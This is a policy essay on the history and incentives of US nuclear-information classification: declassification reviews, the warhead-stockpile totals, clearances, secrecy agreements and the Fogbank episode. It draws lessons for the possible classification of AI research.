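In 1999, amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs, Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendment, which extended the law to records that agencies had already cleared for release. Energy Department staff went through files on the open shelves of the National Archives, including some that researchers had been reading for years, and removed whatever they judged to be secret.

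*How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006), published by the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, reports the results. The department had surveyed 204 million pages and withdrawn 6,640 of them, or about one in 31,000, from 2,766 documents. Of the withdrawn pages, 2,314 contained Restricted Data, or about one in every 88,000 pages surveyed. The other 4,326 contained Formerly Restricted Data.

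The department spent $21.7 million from 1999 to 2006, or about $7,850 for each document and $3,270 for each withdrawn page. (Burr rounds the total up to $22 million in one place and gives $3,313 per page.) The published average is 9 cents for each page surveyed, but the totals give 10.6 cents. The published figure may come from dividing pages by dollars instead of dollars by pages, since the department surveyed about 9.4 pages for each dollar it spent.

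These averages combine batches with very different rates. Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, described one in which reviewers withdrew 736 of about 465,000 pages, or one in 630. An earlier batch yielded 115 of 150,000 pages, or about one in 1,300 (Aftergood, 2006). The most common problem was disclosure of the location of former weapons depots.

The value of the search depends mainly on the 2,314 pages of Restricted Data. If even one of them could have saved a foreign weapons programme a year of work, the search was well worth $22 million. Burr accepts that the department had good reason to look for design information, but doubts that a foreign government would have found it among 200 million pages. Withdrawing a page also didn't remove the copies researchers had already made. Burr is more critical of the effort spent on information about old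 depots and deployments, much of which he thinks was barely sensitive, if at all.

The search removed very little of what was already public. The page-by-page requirement has probably mattered more, because it applies to records that no one outside government has seen. The National Archives' *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* shows that the requirement is still in the federal code. Reviewers kept finding trivial nuclear facts, and each one could hold up a whole document. Officials took until August 2016, almost eighteen years after the 1998 law, to declassify even the fact that a retired weapon had once been at a closed site in the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Secrecy Policy Relaxed, a Bit*, the National Declassification Center said that repeated discoveries of such facts had "impeded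 the prompt declassification of many documents".

### Public numbers that became secret

Some reversals required no new law. In the 1960s and 1970s American defence secretaries regularly told the public how many long-range missiles the country had: 1,000 Minuteman, 54 Titan II and 656 on submarines. They wanted the Soviet Union to know. By 2006 Pentagon reviewers were blacking out these numbers in old documents, including charts copied from a report Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had published in 1971. The National Security Archive appealed and drew press attention to the deletions, and on 26 September 2006 the Pentagon released the charts in full.

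The reviewers had not removed Laird's report from libraries, so anyone could still look up the figures. They apparently did not know where the charts came from. The mistake was easy to make because the order then in force allowed them to classify information about "military plans, weapons systems, or operations", which fits almost any number about missiles. It was also fairly easy to correct, because the appellants could point to the published original. A researcher who suspects that reviewers have deleted a harmless fact, but has no earlier copy, is in a much weaker position.

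In 1999 the Pentagon acknowledged that it had kept nuclear weapons in Britain and West Germany during the Cold War. Burr found that by 2006 the Pentagon was withholding this information again. It also refused to release information about its nuclear arrangements with Canada, although the Canadian government had declassified its own records of them.

### Moving information back into Restricted Data

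Until 2013, information that had been moved from Restricted Data to Formerly Restricted Data, a less strictly protected category, could not legally be moved back. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to change this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reported his argument that some Formerly Restricted Data contained sensitive design information that needed stronger protection. A department official had earlier given examples, including the systems that arm a weapon and the systems that prevent its unauthorized use.

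In *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* (2012), Steven Aftergood, who ran the federation's project on government secrecy, expected the change to have almost no immediate effect on the public, which could not see either category. He thought it might even help openness in the long run. If the most sensitive material went back to Restricted Data, officials might agree to release the least sensitive, treat the rest as ordinary secrets, and abolish the intermediate category. Congress made the change, and the 2018 rule sets out how the two departments can use it, but the intermediate category still exists.

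### The warhead total

The size of the American nuclear stockpile is the clearest example of a secret that governments have alternately released and withheld. In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the country had 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009, and published the totals for earlier years. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that his group's estimate had been only 87 warheads off.

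This release did not cover later totals, so the total for 30 September 2010 was secret until both departments agreed to release it. When the Federation of American Scientists asked for an up-to-date figure, the Pentagon replied that it was classified. Further releases followed, and in March 2018 the Trump administration published a total of 3,822 for September 2017.

In 2019 the Pentagon refused to declassify the size of the 2018 nuclear stockpile. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*, reported that this was the first refusal in years, and officials gave no reason for it. They refused again after the 2020 election. The Biden administration then published a figure of 3,750 warheads for September 2020, turned down two further requests, and in July 2024 released a figure of 3,748 for September 2023. That was still the latest official figure in February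 2026, when Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimated the stockpile at about 3,700. They wrote that publication "largely depends upon the whims of the administration in power".

No administration withdrew the totals that earlier ones had published, but administrations differed in whether they released new ones. To withhold new totals, a government only had to refuse a request or leave it unanswered. The same could happen with classified tests of AI models. Officials might publish one model's results and keep the next model's secret, and the old results would be little help in judging the current risk.

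### Controls that remain after declassification

A declassified nuclear fact can still be illegal to share. In 1981 Congress created a category called Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which covers things like security arrangements at nuclear plants and expressly includes declassified weapon information. The Energy Department can withhold such information if its release would significantly increase the risk of theft, sabotage or illegal bomb-making, and people who disclose it improperly can face penalties.

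Export rules still restrict some of the reactor knowledge that was declassified in the 1950s. An American engineer can teach from a published reactor textbook anywhere, but the engineer's company needs government authorization to give a foreign customer unpublished design calculations, even if they are unclassified. The rules grant that authorization in advance for many friendly countries, but for others the company has to apply to the energy secretary. The same rules can apply when the company shares the calculations with a foreign employee in the United States.

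Agencies also withhold unclassified material in response to individual requests. In July 2026, *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, had blacked out an entire unclassified summary about the ageing of plutonium in American weapons. A month later, *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (Fretwell, 2026) reported that the government had released an unredacted summary of a study on the subject. The study found that the plutonium cores were beginning to age but were still adequate, although it recommended going ahead with the production of new ones. Opponents of two planned factories, expected to cost more than $30 billion, had been asking for that information while the government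 was already committed to building them.

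## Why officials classify too much, and what has made them release

In 2006, Pentagon reviewers blacked out missile numbers that had long been published. They had nothing obvious to gain from it, but they had little reason to check whether the numbers were already public, because superiors rarely punish anyone for withholding too much. Reviewers in other agencies are in much the same position, so files can stay closed for decades even if nobody particularly wants to hide their contents.

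### The reviewer's choice

Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to release an old file. Release would benefit the public by V, but it has a probability p of causing harm of size H. The country gains from release if V is greater than p × H.

The reviewer faces different losses. If a release does harm, superiors may reprimand the reviewer or withdraw the reviewer's clearance, which can end a career. Call that loss B. If the reviewer withholds the file, someone might complain or appeal, which takes a little of the reviewer's time. Call the average loss C. A reviewer who considered only personal interests would ignore the public benefit, V, and release the file only if C were greater than p × B.

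In this invented example, releasing a file is worth $50,000 to the public and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, so the country would gain $40,000 on average from release. If the release went wrong, the reviewer would suffer the equivalent of a $300,000 loss, which makes the reviewer's expected loss $300. Withholding the file takes an average of only $20 worth of the reviewer's time to handle complaints, so the reviewer withholds it.

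With these numbers, the country would benefit from releasing any such file with a risk of harm below one in 200, but the reviewer would release only those with a risk below one in 15,000. Files between those limits would stay secret even though the country would benefit from their release.

Most reviewers are more public-spirited than this one, and most follow written guides instead of making a fresh calculation for each file. But the people who write the guides face the same imbalance. The result appears in the *2017 Report to the President* from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives. In fiscal 2017, ISOO's assessors gave agencies' declassification programmes fairly high scores, yet reviewers released only 55 percent of the pages they examined. ISOO concluded that the reviewers had probably applied their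 guidance correctly and that the guidance was "overly risk-averse".

C is small partly because few people inside the system complain. Anyone with authorized access to a classified document may formally challenge its classification. Agencies reported 721 challenges in fiscal 2017, or about one for every 69,000 of the roughly 49.4 million derivative classification decisions they made that year. The six largest intelligence agencies reported only three. Officials upheld the classification in 88 percent of cases and overturned at least part of it in 8 percent.

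In *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, Lauren Harper proposed financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for staff who successfully challenge a classification. Both would discourage withholding, although an agency would still have to admit that it had overclassified something.

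### How one decision multiplies

Derivative classifiers have a similar incentive. An engineer who is unsure whether a paragraph restates a secret can mark it Secret with no further trouble, but leaving it unmarked will lead to an investigation if it does restate one.

Official counts show roughly how many new markings follow from each original decision. ISOO's *Report to the President* for fiscal 2001 gives that year's figures, and Price (2015) reproduced the 2014 figures in *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*.

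| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative decisions per original decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 260,678 | 32.8 million | 126 |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77.5 million | 1,656 |
| 2017 | 58,501 | 49.4 million | 845 |

Part of the increase after 2001 occurred because agencies began counting more emails and other electronic material. The derivative figures are also estimates that ISOO could not verify. One agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but ISOO's inspectors found that most were email replies or forwarded copies, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Those emails may contain no new secrets, but a reviewer may still have to read them one day.

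Poor classification guides make overclassification worse, because an employee with an unclear guide has to guess, and the safer guess is usually the higher level. ISOO (2024) examined 38 guides and found that 70 percent lacked something the rules required. About a third failed to give a classification level for every piece of information they covered. In fiscal 2024 inspectors looked at nine more, and only one met all the requirements.

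Several agencies may have a say in whether a document is released. A diplomatic cable from the 1980s, for example, might contain information from the State Department, the CIA and the Pentagon. The National Archives may hold the cable, but it cannot declassify another agency's information, so it refers the relevant passages to each agency. Harper writes that the State Department often approves a release and the CIA then overrules it. If four agencies each independently approved 80 percent of documents, only 41 percent would get all four approvals.

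Referrals also take time. In fiscal 2017, almost all requests to review particular documents required consulting at least one other agency, and ISOO said this was why so many took more than a year.

### More secrets than reviewers can read

In fiscal 2017 agencies reviewed 83.8 million pages for possible release and declassified 46 million, fewer than the number of new derivative classification decisions they made that year. The comparison is crude, because a decision may cover one page or a hundred, and agencies eventually destroy many records without sending them to the archives. But the review backlog was probably growing.

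In 2017, members of the public made 6,540 requests for agencies to review particular documents, and agencies closed 4,581. By the end of the year, 20,556 requests had been waiting for more than twelve months, 50 percent more than a year earlier. If agencies had kept closing 4,581 a year, they would have needed about four and a half years to clear those requests, even if nobody had submitted a new one.

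Agencies spent very little on declassification. They estimated that the whole classification system cost $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017, of which $102.58 million, or 56 cents of every $100, went to declassification. The declassification staff they reported has since fallen by a third in two years, from the equivalent of 2,058 full-time employees in fiscal 2022 to 1,877 in 2023 and 1,384 in 2024. Most of those who remained in 2024 were answering requests or dealing with courts and Congress, and only 390 worked on the automatic release of old records.

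Electronic records have made the task larger. ISOO (2019) wrote that the government was managing petabytes of electronic data with systems designed for paper. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and no plausible number of people could read that much text line by line. In November 2026 the Pentagon introduced a system to help manage its growing quantity of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). An AI company's engineers also do much of their work in chat messages and shared documents, so classifying their research could quickly produce a similar backlog.

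### Figures that nobody collects any more

The best government-wide figures on secrecy end in 2017. On 21 September 2018 ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, suspended the two forms agencies used to report their classification decisions and costs. In *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (2018), he described this as the first step towards more accurate reporting. ISOO waived the forms again for fiscal 2020, and Harper found that, as of September 2026, it had not resumed publishing government-wide counts of decisions.

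The next annual report was 12 pages, down from 69 the year before. *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, noted that the report left out total costs, formal challenges, the number of pages reviewed and released, and data on requests for review.

Bradley had good reason to distrust the old numbers. ISOO continued to ask agencies what they spent on investigating people for security clearances, and they reported $1.5 billion for fiscal 2021, $714 million for 2022, about $300 million for 2023 and $983 million for 2024. ISOO thought agencies were probably counting differently each year and called the cost-estimating process "useless". But when ISOO dropped the unreliable counts of classification decisions, it didn't replace them, so nobody outside government can tell whether officials have classified more or less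 since 2017.

The gap also complicates reform. Harper wants Congress to make each agency spend 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification, so an agency would first have to work out those costs. At the 2017 level, agencies would have to spend about $1.84 billion on declassification, roughly eighteen times what they spent then.

### Reforms since 1997

In March 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan recommended that Congress set the rules for classification by statute, and that officials classify information only if they could demonstrate a need to protect it. Congress has never passed such a law. Harper writes that the recommendation was "largely ignored", which is true of the main proposal, but the commission also wanted a national centre to coordinate declassification, and President Obama created one at the National Archives by a 2009 order.

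The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required better training and let agencies consider accurate classification when they awarded bonuses. It also required inspectors general to evaluate their own agencies twice by the end of September 2016. The president and the agencies still decided what counted as a national security secret.

Inspections found little improvement in how officials marked documents. ISOO found 115 errors per 100 documents in fiscal 2009 and 112 in 2017, although it had chosen many of the agencies in the later sample because it suspected problems there. It also returned to six agencies and found that they had corrected only 39 percent of the faults from earlier inspections. A missing release date or list of sources makes it harder for a later reviewer to decide whether to release a document, though most marking errors do not make a document more secret than it should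 be.

The White House began another review of the classification system in June 2022. The review had produced no new policies by the end of fiscal 2024, and ISOO's director wrote in August 2025 that the system had "operated largely unchanged for over seventy years". In May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, was still treating overclassification as a priority. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) called for modernization and more money, much as ISOO had eight years earlier.

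### How much of the secrecy is excessive

Some evidence points the other way. Officials made 2,030,770 original classification decisions in fiscal 1987, according to ISOO's *FY 1987 Report to the President*. In 2016 they made 39,240, or 98 percent fewer. The number of officials with authority to make those decisions fell from 6,721 in 1987 to 1,661 in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) welcomed the 2016 figure as the lowest on record but warned against reading too much into it.

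Once a classification guide covers a subject, employees can classify new documents about it without another original decision. Taking away an official's authority to make original decisions may change very little if the official rarely uses it. In fiscal 2024, inspectors found an agency where four people had this authority but none had used it in nearly fifteen years.

The fall in derivative decisions, by more than a third between 2014 and 2017, is harder to dismiss. The estimates are poor, but ISOO thought that many agencies counted fairly consistently from year to year. Its inspectors also found overclassification in only 40 of the 1,006 documents they examined in 2017. That figure is probably too low, since an inspector who compares a document with its guide would not notice if the guide itself required too much secrecy. But it suggests that employees usually follow their instructions.

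Some caution is also justified. An official can release a withheld file later but cannot take back one that a foreign government has copied. Facts that are harmless separately may together identify an informant, and the reviewer seldom knows which of them an adversary already has. If the possible harm in the earlier example were $100 million instead of $10 million, the expected harm would be $100,000, twice the public benefit, and the self-interested reviewer would be right to withhold the file. Historians who criticize an old decision usually know how events turned out, but the official who made it did not.

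This argument is strong for protecting the name of a living informant, but much weaker for most fifty-year-old papers. Yet in fiscal 2017 reviewers released only 35 percent of the pages they examined in the programme for records of about that age, down from 79 percent the year before. ISOO attributed the drop to lawsuits over other records, which had taken staff and money away from the programme. Those lawsuits did not make the older records more dangerous to release, so at least some of the pages probably stayed closed for lack of staff.

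### Automatic release after twenty-five years

The automatic release that President Clinton ordered in 1995 requires officials to act if they want to keep old records secret. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of the year in which they turn twenty-five unless an agency exempts them.

Under the order, agencies declassified more than 204 million pages in fiscal 1997, its second year, according to ISOO's *1997 Report to the President* (1998). The total fell to almost 75 million in ISOO's *2000 Report to the President* (2001) and to 46 million in 2017. Agencies had probably released the easiest files first, and in 1998 Congress began to require page-by-page checks for nuclear information.

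Agencies reviewed files before the twenty-five-year deadline and claimed exemptions for what they wanted to keep secret. The present order allows exemptions in nine categories, including human sources, codes, current war plans and information whose release would seriously harm foreign relations. Exempt records normally come up for release again at fifty years, and an agency can ask to keep a few of them secret beyond seventy-five.

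Exemptions kept more than the sensitive material closed, because reviewers generally passed or failed a whole document. One sensitive sentence could keep fifty pages closed. About 37 million pages failed in fiscal 2017, and ISOO had no reliable estimate of how many exempt records were waiting for their second review. When someone requested a particular document, reviewers instead blacked out the sensitive parts and released the rest. Agencies estimated that they released 51 percent of requested material in full that year and 40 percent in part. Requesters may choose documents that are more likely to be released, but much of the difference in results probably comes from redaction.

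In ISOO's *Annual Report to the President* (2023), issued shortly before he retired, Bradley recommended ending automatic declassification in its current form. He said it could not keep up with existing paper records, let alone digital ones, and that most would probably never be declassified.

Even a small and famous set of records can remain closed. The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to release as much of the Commission's work as possible. In September 2026, as the twenty-fifth anniversary of the attacks approached, the declassification board was still pressing for the release of two sets of Commission records, as it explained in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026). One is a 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings, and the other consists of seventeen interview records.

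### The appeals panel

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which Clinton's order also created, weakens an agency's power to veto the release of its secrets. Its members come from the National Security Council staff, the Justice, State and Defense Departments, the national intelligence director's office and the National Archives. The CIA joins when its information is at issue. The panel decides by vote, so an agency that loses must accept the decision or appeal to the president.

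In fiscal 2017 the panel ruled on 338 documents that agencies had refused to release in full. It declassified 58 percent of them entirely and 35 percent in part, and upheld the agency completely on the other 7 percent. The figures don't measure how often agencies are wrong overall, because people appeal when they think they can win. But the panel's members see the same secret information as the agency, and most of them work for departments with secrets of their own, so when they vote to release more, the original refusal was probably too cautious.

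The panel is also very slow. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals, covering 436 pages, and closed another 44 because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn them. It received 34 new ones, so its backlog of about 1,200 shrank by 24. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take fifty years. One appeal it decided that year, with a case number beginning with 2014, concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the panel released every document in full.

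Six researchers had filed nearly 80 percent of the appeals outstanding in fiscal 2022. Bradley wanted the panel to give priority to records of wide public interest, which might produce more useful releases. But more than half of the cases had reached the panel because an agency had failed to answer within a year. If the panel turned those cases away, agencies would have even less reason to answer.

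### The Kennedy records board

Congress went further with the records of President John F. Kennedy's assassination. A 1992 law made immediate release the default and created a temporary board of five private citizens to enforce it. An agency that wanted to postpone a release had to give the board clear and convincing evidence of harm. If the board rejected the request, only the president could overrule it.

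The president nominated the board's members and the Senate confirmed them. They had no careers in the agencies to protect, and their job was to open files. Between 1994 and 1998 they ruled on more than 27,000 documents. Agencies agreed to release over 33,000 more without making the board rule on each one. No other American mechanism has overcome official caution so thoroughly on a subject that intelligence agencies wanted to keep secret.

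The Kennedy board closed with some records still withheld. The law required the government to release the rest by October 2017 unless the president certified that doing so would cause harm. Presidents Trump and Biden both allowed further delays, and ISOO recorded that the declassification board was still advising on plans for the remaining records in fiscal 2023. Trump ordered their full release in January 2025, and the National Archives published tens of thousands of pages that March, more than 26 years after the Kennedy board had closed.

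The Kennedy board also had an unusual advantage because millions of people wanted to know who had killed the president. Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK* had turned that curiosity into pressure on Congress. Similar public demand for an obsolete method of training AI models is hard to imagine, though there might be some for the records of an AI accident.

### Automated review

Software could remove one of the main obstacles, the time it takes people to read old files. The State Department, which has made the most progress, began using AI in 2022 to help review diplomatic cables for declassification, and it first released records reviewed this way in late 2023. By June 2024 the system had reviewed 450,000 cables. Cables are well suited to the task because they are electronic text in a fairly standard format, whereas many other classified records are still on paper.

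Other agencies have moved more slowly. In May 2025 the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security told the declassification board that it was testing AI on real data to find suitable models. In July the CIA demonstrated several tools that speed up parts of its own process. In November, board members still described AI-assisted declassification in terms of pilot projects.

Software that read documents faster would not change the reviewer's incentives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program clears a million pages and misses a secret on one page in ten thousand. It would release a hundred secrets, and the official who approved the batch would be held responsible for all of them. That official could send every doubtful page to a human reviewer, which would recreate much of the queue, or set the program to withhold every doubtful page, which would speed up refusals.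 Agencies would still have to agree on whether to release information that belonged to more than one of them.

AI can help employees write classified documents as well as review them. Harper warns of an "explosion" of derivative classification decisions as new technologies spread through classified networks. By late 2026, automated review had made it practical to examine some large sets of uniform records, but no published figures showed that the government was releasing secrets faster than it created them.

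## Clearances and the lifelong duties of people who held them

People who do classified research remember what is in the files, so the government also controls what they do with that knowledge, through clearances and signed secrecy agreements. If a company accepts a classified project, a machine-learning researcher there who is an American citizen may wait most of a year for permission to join it, and the agreement she signs will bind her for the rest of her life.

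### Getting a clearance

The researcher's employer must sponsor her for a clearance, and it needs a facility clearance to do so. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check her answers, and another official, the adjudicator, decides whether to trust her.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that covers the clearance system, reported the average waits for contractors' staff that officials presented in fiscal 2026.

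| Stage | Secret (days) | Top Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

A Top Secret clearance took about eight months, and by then a better technique might have replaced the one the applicant was waiting to work on.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a much shorter average for Top Secret investigations, 60 days, because the council, which oversees vetting across the government, left out the slowest tenth of cases. If both averages described the same people, that slowest tenth would have waited about 430 days for the investigation alone. This estimate is rough because the groups differ somewhat. The slow cases probably include many applicants who have lived abroad or have close relatives there, and many AI researchers fit that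 description.

The number of pending investigations has also grown, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Adding 5,000 AI researchers would increase it by only about 3 percent, so the system could probably absorb them. Some could start work before their vetting is finished. The council estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted begin work on a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data.

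Once a researcher has her clearance, automated checks of official records replace periodic reinvestigations. If she moves to another cleared employer, the new employer can usually rely on her existing clearance. Such transfers took up to two days within the Pentagon. An unresolved alert from the automated checks can delay a move for much longer, and contractors have complained that officials don't give them a reliable date for resolving an alert.

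### What she promises

Before she sees any classified information, the researcher signs Standard Form 312, which the government reprints and explains in its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. She promises to "never divulge" classified information unless she has verified that the government has authorized the recipient to receive it, or she has written permission to disclose it. She also assigns to the government any money she earns from an unauthorized disclosure. These obligations apply while she has access and "at all times thereafter".

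Some of a cleared researcher's duties end when she leaves her job. She returns her documents, loses access to classified systems, and no longer has to report foreign travel or undergo checks to keep her clearance. But her promise not to disclose classified information still binds her, and it covers what she remembers as well as what she had on paper.

A researcher who signs Standard Form 312 makes her promise of secrecy to the United States, and her employer is not a party to it. If another company buys the laboratory, the new owner may take over her ordinary employment agreement and could waive its confidentiality clause, but it cannot waive Standard Form 312. If the government held shares in the laboratory and sold them, she would still be bound, because the government did not receive her promise as a shareholder.

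A researcher's duty to keep a fact secret normally ends when officials declassify it. The form she signed also allows the government to release her in writing, and a court could rule that the information is no longer under government control. But if a newspaper prints the secret, she still isn't allowed to confirm it. She also won't necessarily hear when a secret is declassified, so if she signed at thirty, she might still be keeping quiet at seventy about methods that officials released decades earlier.

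### Review of later writing

If the project is in a compartment, the researcher will probably sign a second agreement. As early as the 1980s, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described separate forms for compartmented intelligence and for many special access programs.

People who sign the agreement for compartmented intelligence must, for the rest of their lives, submit any writing that might contain or derive from that intelligence, even fiction, before they show it to an outsider. The agency promises an answer within thirty working days. Standard Form 312 does not require signers to submit their manuscripts.

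The courts have enforced such promises strictly. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who served in Vietnam, agreed in 1968 to submit to the agency anything he wrote about it, and signed a similar agreement when he left in 1976. He then published a book about the end of the war, *Decent Interval*, without showing it to the CIA. When the government sued him, it conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

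Snepp still lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six justices held that he had broken a duty of trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained. They imposed a constructive trust, which required him to give the government all his profits from the book. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. The majority reasoned that a former officer cannot judge alone what is harmless, since the agency may know that an innocent-looking detail would expose a source.

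Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the promise existed to protect secrets and that no secret had come out. He compared the promise to a non-compete agreement, which courts enforce only within limits. The majority answered that private law meant to preserve competition "has no bearing" on a CIA secrecy agreement. This matters to AI companies because many are in California, where the law voids most non-compete agreements and researchers move easily between rivals. The researcher could still join a competitor, but California's policy would be a poor defence if she disclosed a federal secret to her new employer.

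The Supreme Court did leave authors some protection. If Snepp had submitted his manuscript and refused to make the cuts the CIA wanted, the agency would have had to ask a court to stop publication.

Four decades later, five former government employees challenged the whole review system. One of them, Mark Fallon, alleged that officials had cut his book to spare the CIA embarrassment, according to the Free Speech Center. The plaintiffs argued that the rules were too vague about what to submit and gave reviewers too much discretion. The Fourth Circuit found the rules reasonable and clear enough in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines*, decided in June 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the plaintiffs.

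Because Snepp and the *Edgar* plaintiffs had all worked for the government, an engineer at a private AI company might persuade a court that review of her unclassified writing goes too far. She would find it much harder to defend disclosing classified material. Even a prompt review would delay each paper by six weeks, and she could miss a conference deadline or see another group publish first. She would also have to work out whether an idea came from the compartment or from something she had read since, and the safe course would be to submit nearly everything.

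### Fogbank and lost knowledge

Secrecy can also make knowledge easier to lose. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in several American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The government stopped making it around 1990 and later dismantled the production building, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76, which required more Fogbank.

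According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the US nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. Managers considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea, partly because the agency had made Fogbank before and they were confident it could do so again. The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 engineers found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to fix them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due. That warhead was finished a year later.

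GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. About a third of that, $22 million, went directly on relearning the process and solving the production problems. Another $23 million went on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In an August 2009 reply, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprinted, it blamed the normal difficulty of restarting a complex process, though it agreed that the retirements had made this harder. Both accounts may be right. Engineers eventually traced the trouble to an impurity that the material depended on, which the old purification method had left in and the new one removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written down why their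 process worked.

Secrecy probably made the loss more likely, although GAO did not blame compartments for it and an ordinary factory can lose a process in the same way. Fogbank's composition, purpose and manufacture were all secret, so no commercial producer made it for other customers and no university taught the method. When the small group inside the compartment dispersed, nobody outside had a reason or a right to maintain the skill. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now has a research centre dedicated to preserving weapons knowledge.

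AI teams keep better records than the Fogbank plant did, because their code and training logs remain after the engineers leave. But they may not write down why they abandoned an approach. In open research, another group would often know the reason. If officials released a classified training method after twenty-five years, outsiders might get the files but find no one who could explain them.

### Who could work on classified AI

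Ordinarily, only American citizens can hold a clearance. A foreigner with rare expertise can sometimes get a limited access authorization, but it goes no higher than Secret and does not cover Restricted Data. Naturalized citizens are eligible, although investigators look closely at their ties abroad. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship.

These rules would exclude a large part of the AI workforce. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those who worked at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. A first degree is a poor guide to citizenship, since many of these people have naturalized, and the sample includes university staff. The leading companies do not publish their researchers'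 citizenship, so outsiders can only guess how many could get a clearance.

Suppose that 40 of a company's 100 researchers were willing to apply for a security clearance and could get one. If they were spread at random through the company, a team of five would have about a 1 percent chance of moving intact onto a classified project. Nearly every team would have to break up, and managers would have to replace some of their best people with whoever was eligible.

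The president could relax the citizenship rule, which rests mainly on an executive order. The United States let Enrico Fermi lead the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, when he was still an Italian citizen and the two countries were at war. But officials may be less flexible about Chinese citizens if they classify AI mainly to keep it from China.

AI companies already restrict access inside their buildings. Even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit the building where its Superintelligence Lab works, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its staff for signs of risk. The companies set these rules themselves, so managers can still admit a trusted foreign colleague.

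Splitting staff by clearance would also change whom companies hired. Managers would favour citizens for any job that might lead to frontier work, and ambitious foreign students would have less reason to join a company whose best projects were closed to them. Cleared researchers would publish less, making it harder to move to a university later. If officials then declassified the work, the company could drop the citizenship rule at once, but its senior researchers would still be those who had risen under it. Many of the people the rule had excluded would have settled elsewhere, some in other countries.

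### What departing staff take with them

Critics of research secrecy can reply that none of this keeps knowledge in place for long. When people leave, they take their tacit knowledge with them, which is the skill and judgement they use but can't fully write down. If a fifth of a classified team left each year, about two-thirds of its original members would be gone after five years. Fogbank supports the critics, because it shows how much a technology can depend on a few people's experience.

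The government would find it very hard to police that experience. Officials could read Snepp's book, and a court could seize his royalties. A researcher who joins another laboratory may disclose a secret by steering her new team away from a method she knows will fail, but nobody is likely to notice. She may not be sure herself whether she is using classified information or ordinary professional skill. Prosecution can also expose secrets. In a letter used at Snepp's trial, William Colby, a former CIA director, explained that the government sometimes dropped cases because it would have had to confirm secrets in open court. Congress passed a law later in 1980 to reduce that problem, but a jury would still need some account of what the defendant gave away.

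By the time the government classified an AI company's methods, many people would already know them, and some would have left the company. They would have signed confidentiality agreements with the company but none with the United States, a gap that the nuclear programme mostly avoided. Officials could ask these people to sign and refuse clearances to those who declined, but that would be a weak threat to anyone who did not want a clearance. To bind the rest, the government would probably need a statute like the Atomic Energy Act, which would raise constitutional difficulties.

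Staff who changed jobs would therefore spread the skills behind classified AI faster than officials released the documents. A researcher who moved to a new company could use much of what she had learned, and perhaps help it catch up with the old one, but she would still need permission to publish how she had done it.

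## National laboratories owned by the state and run by changing contractors

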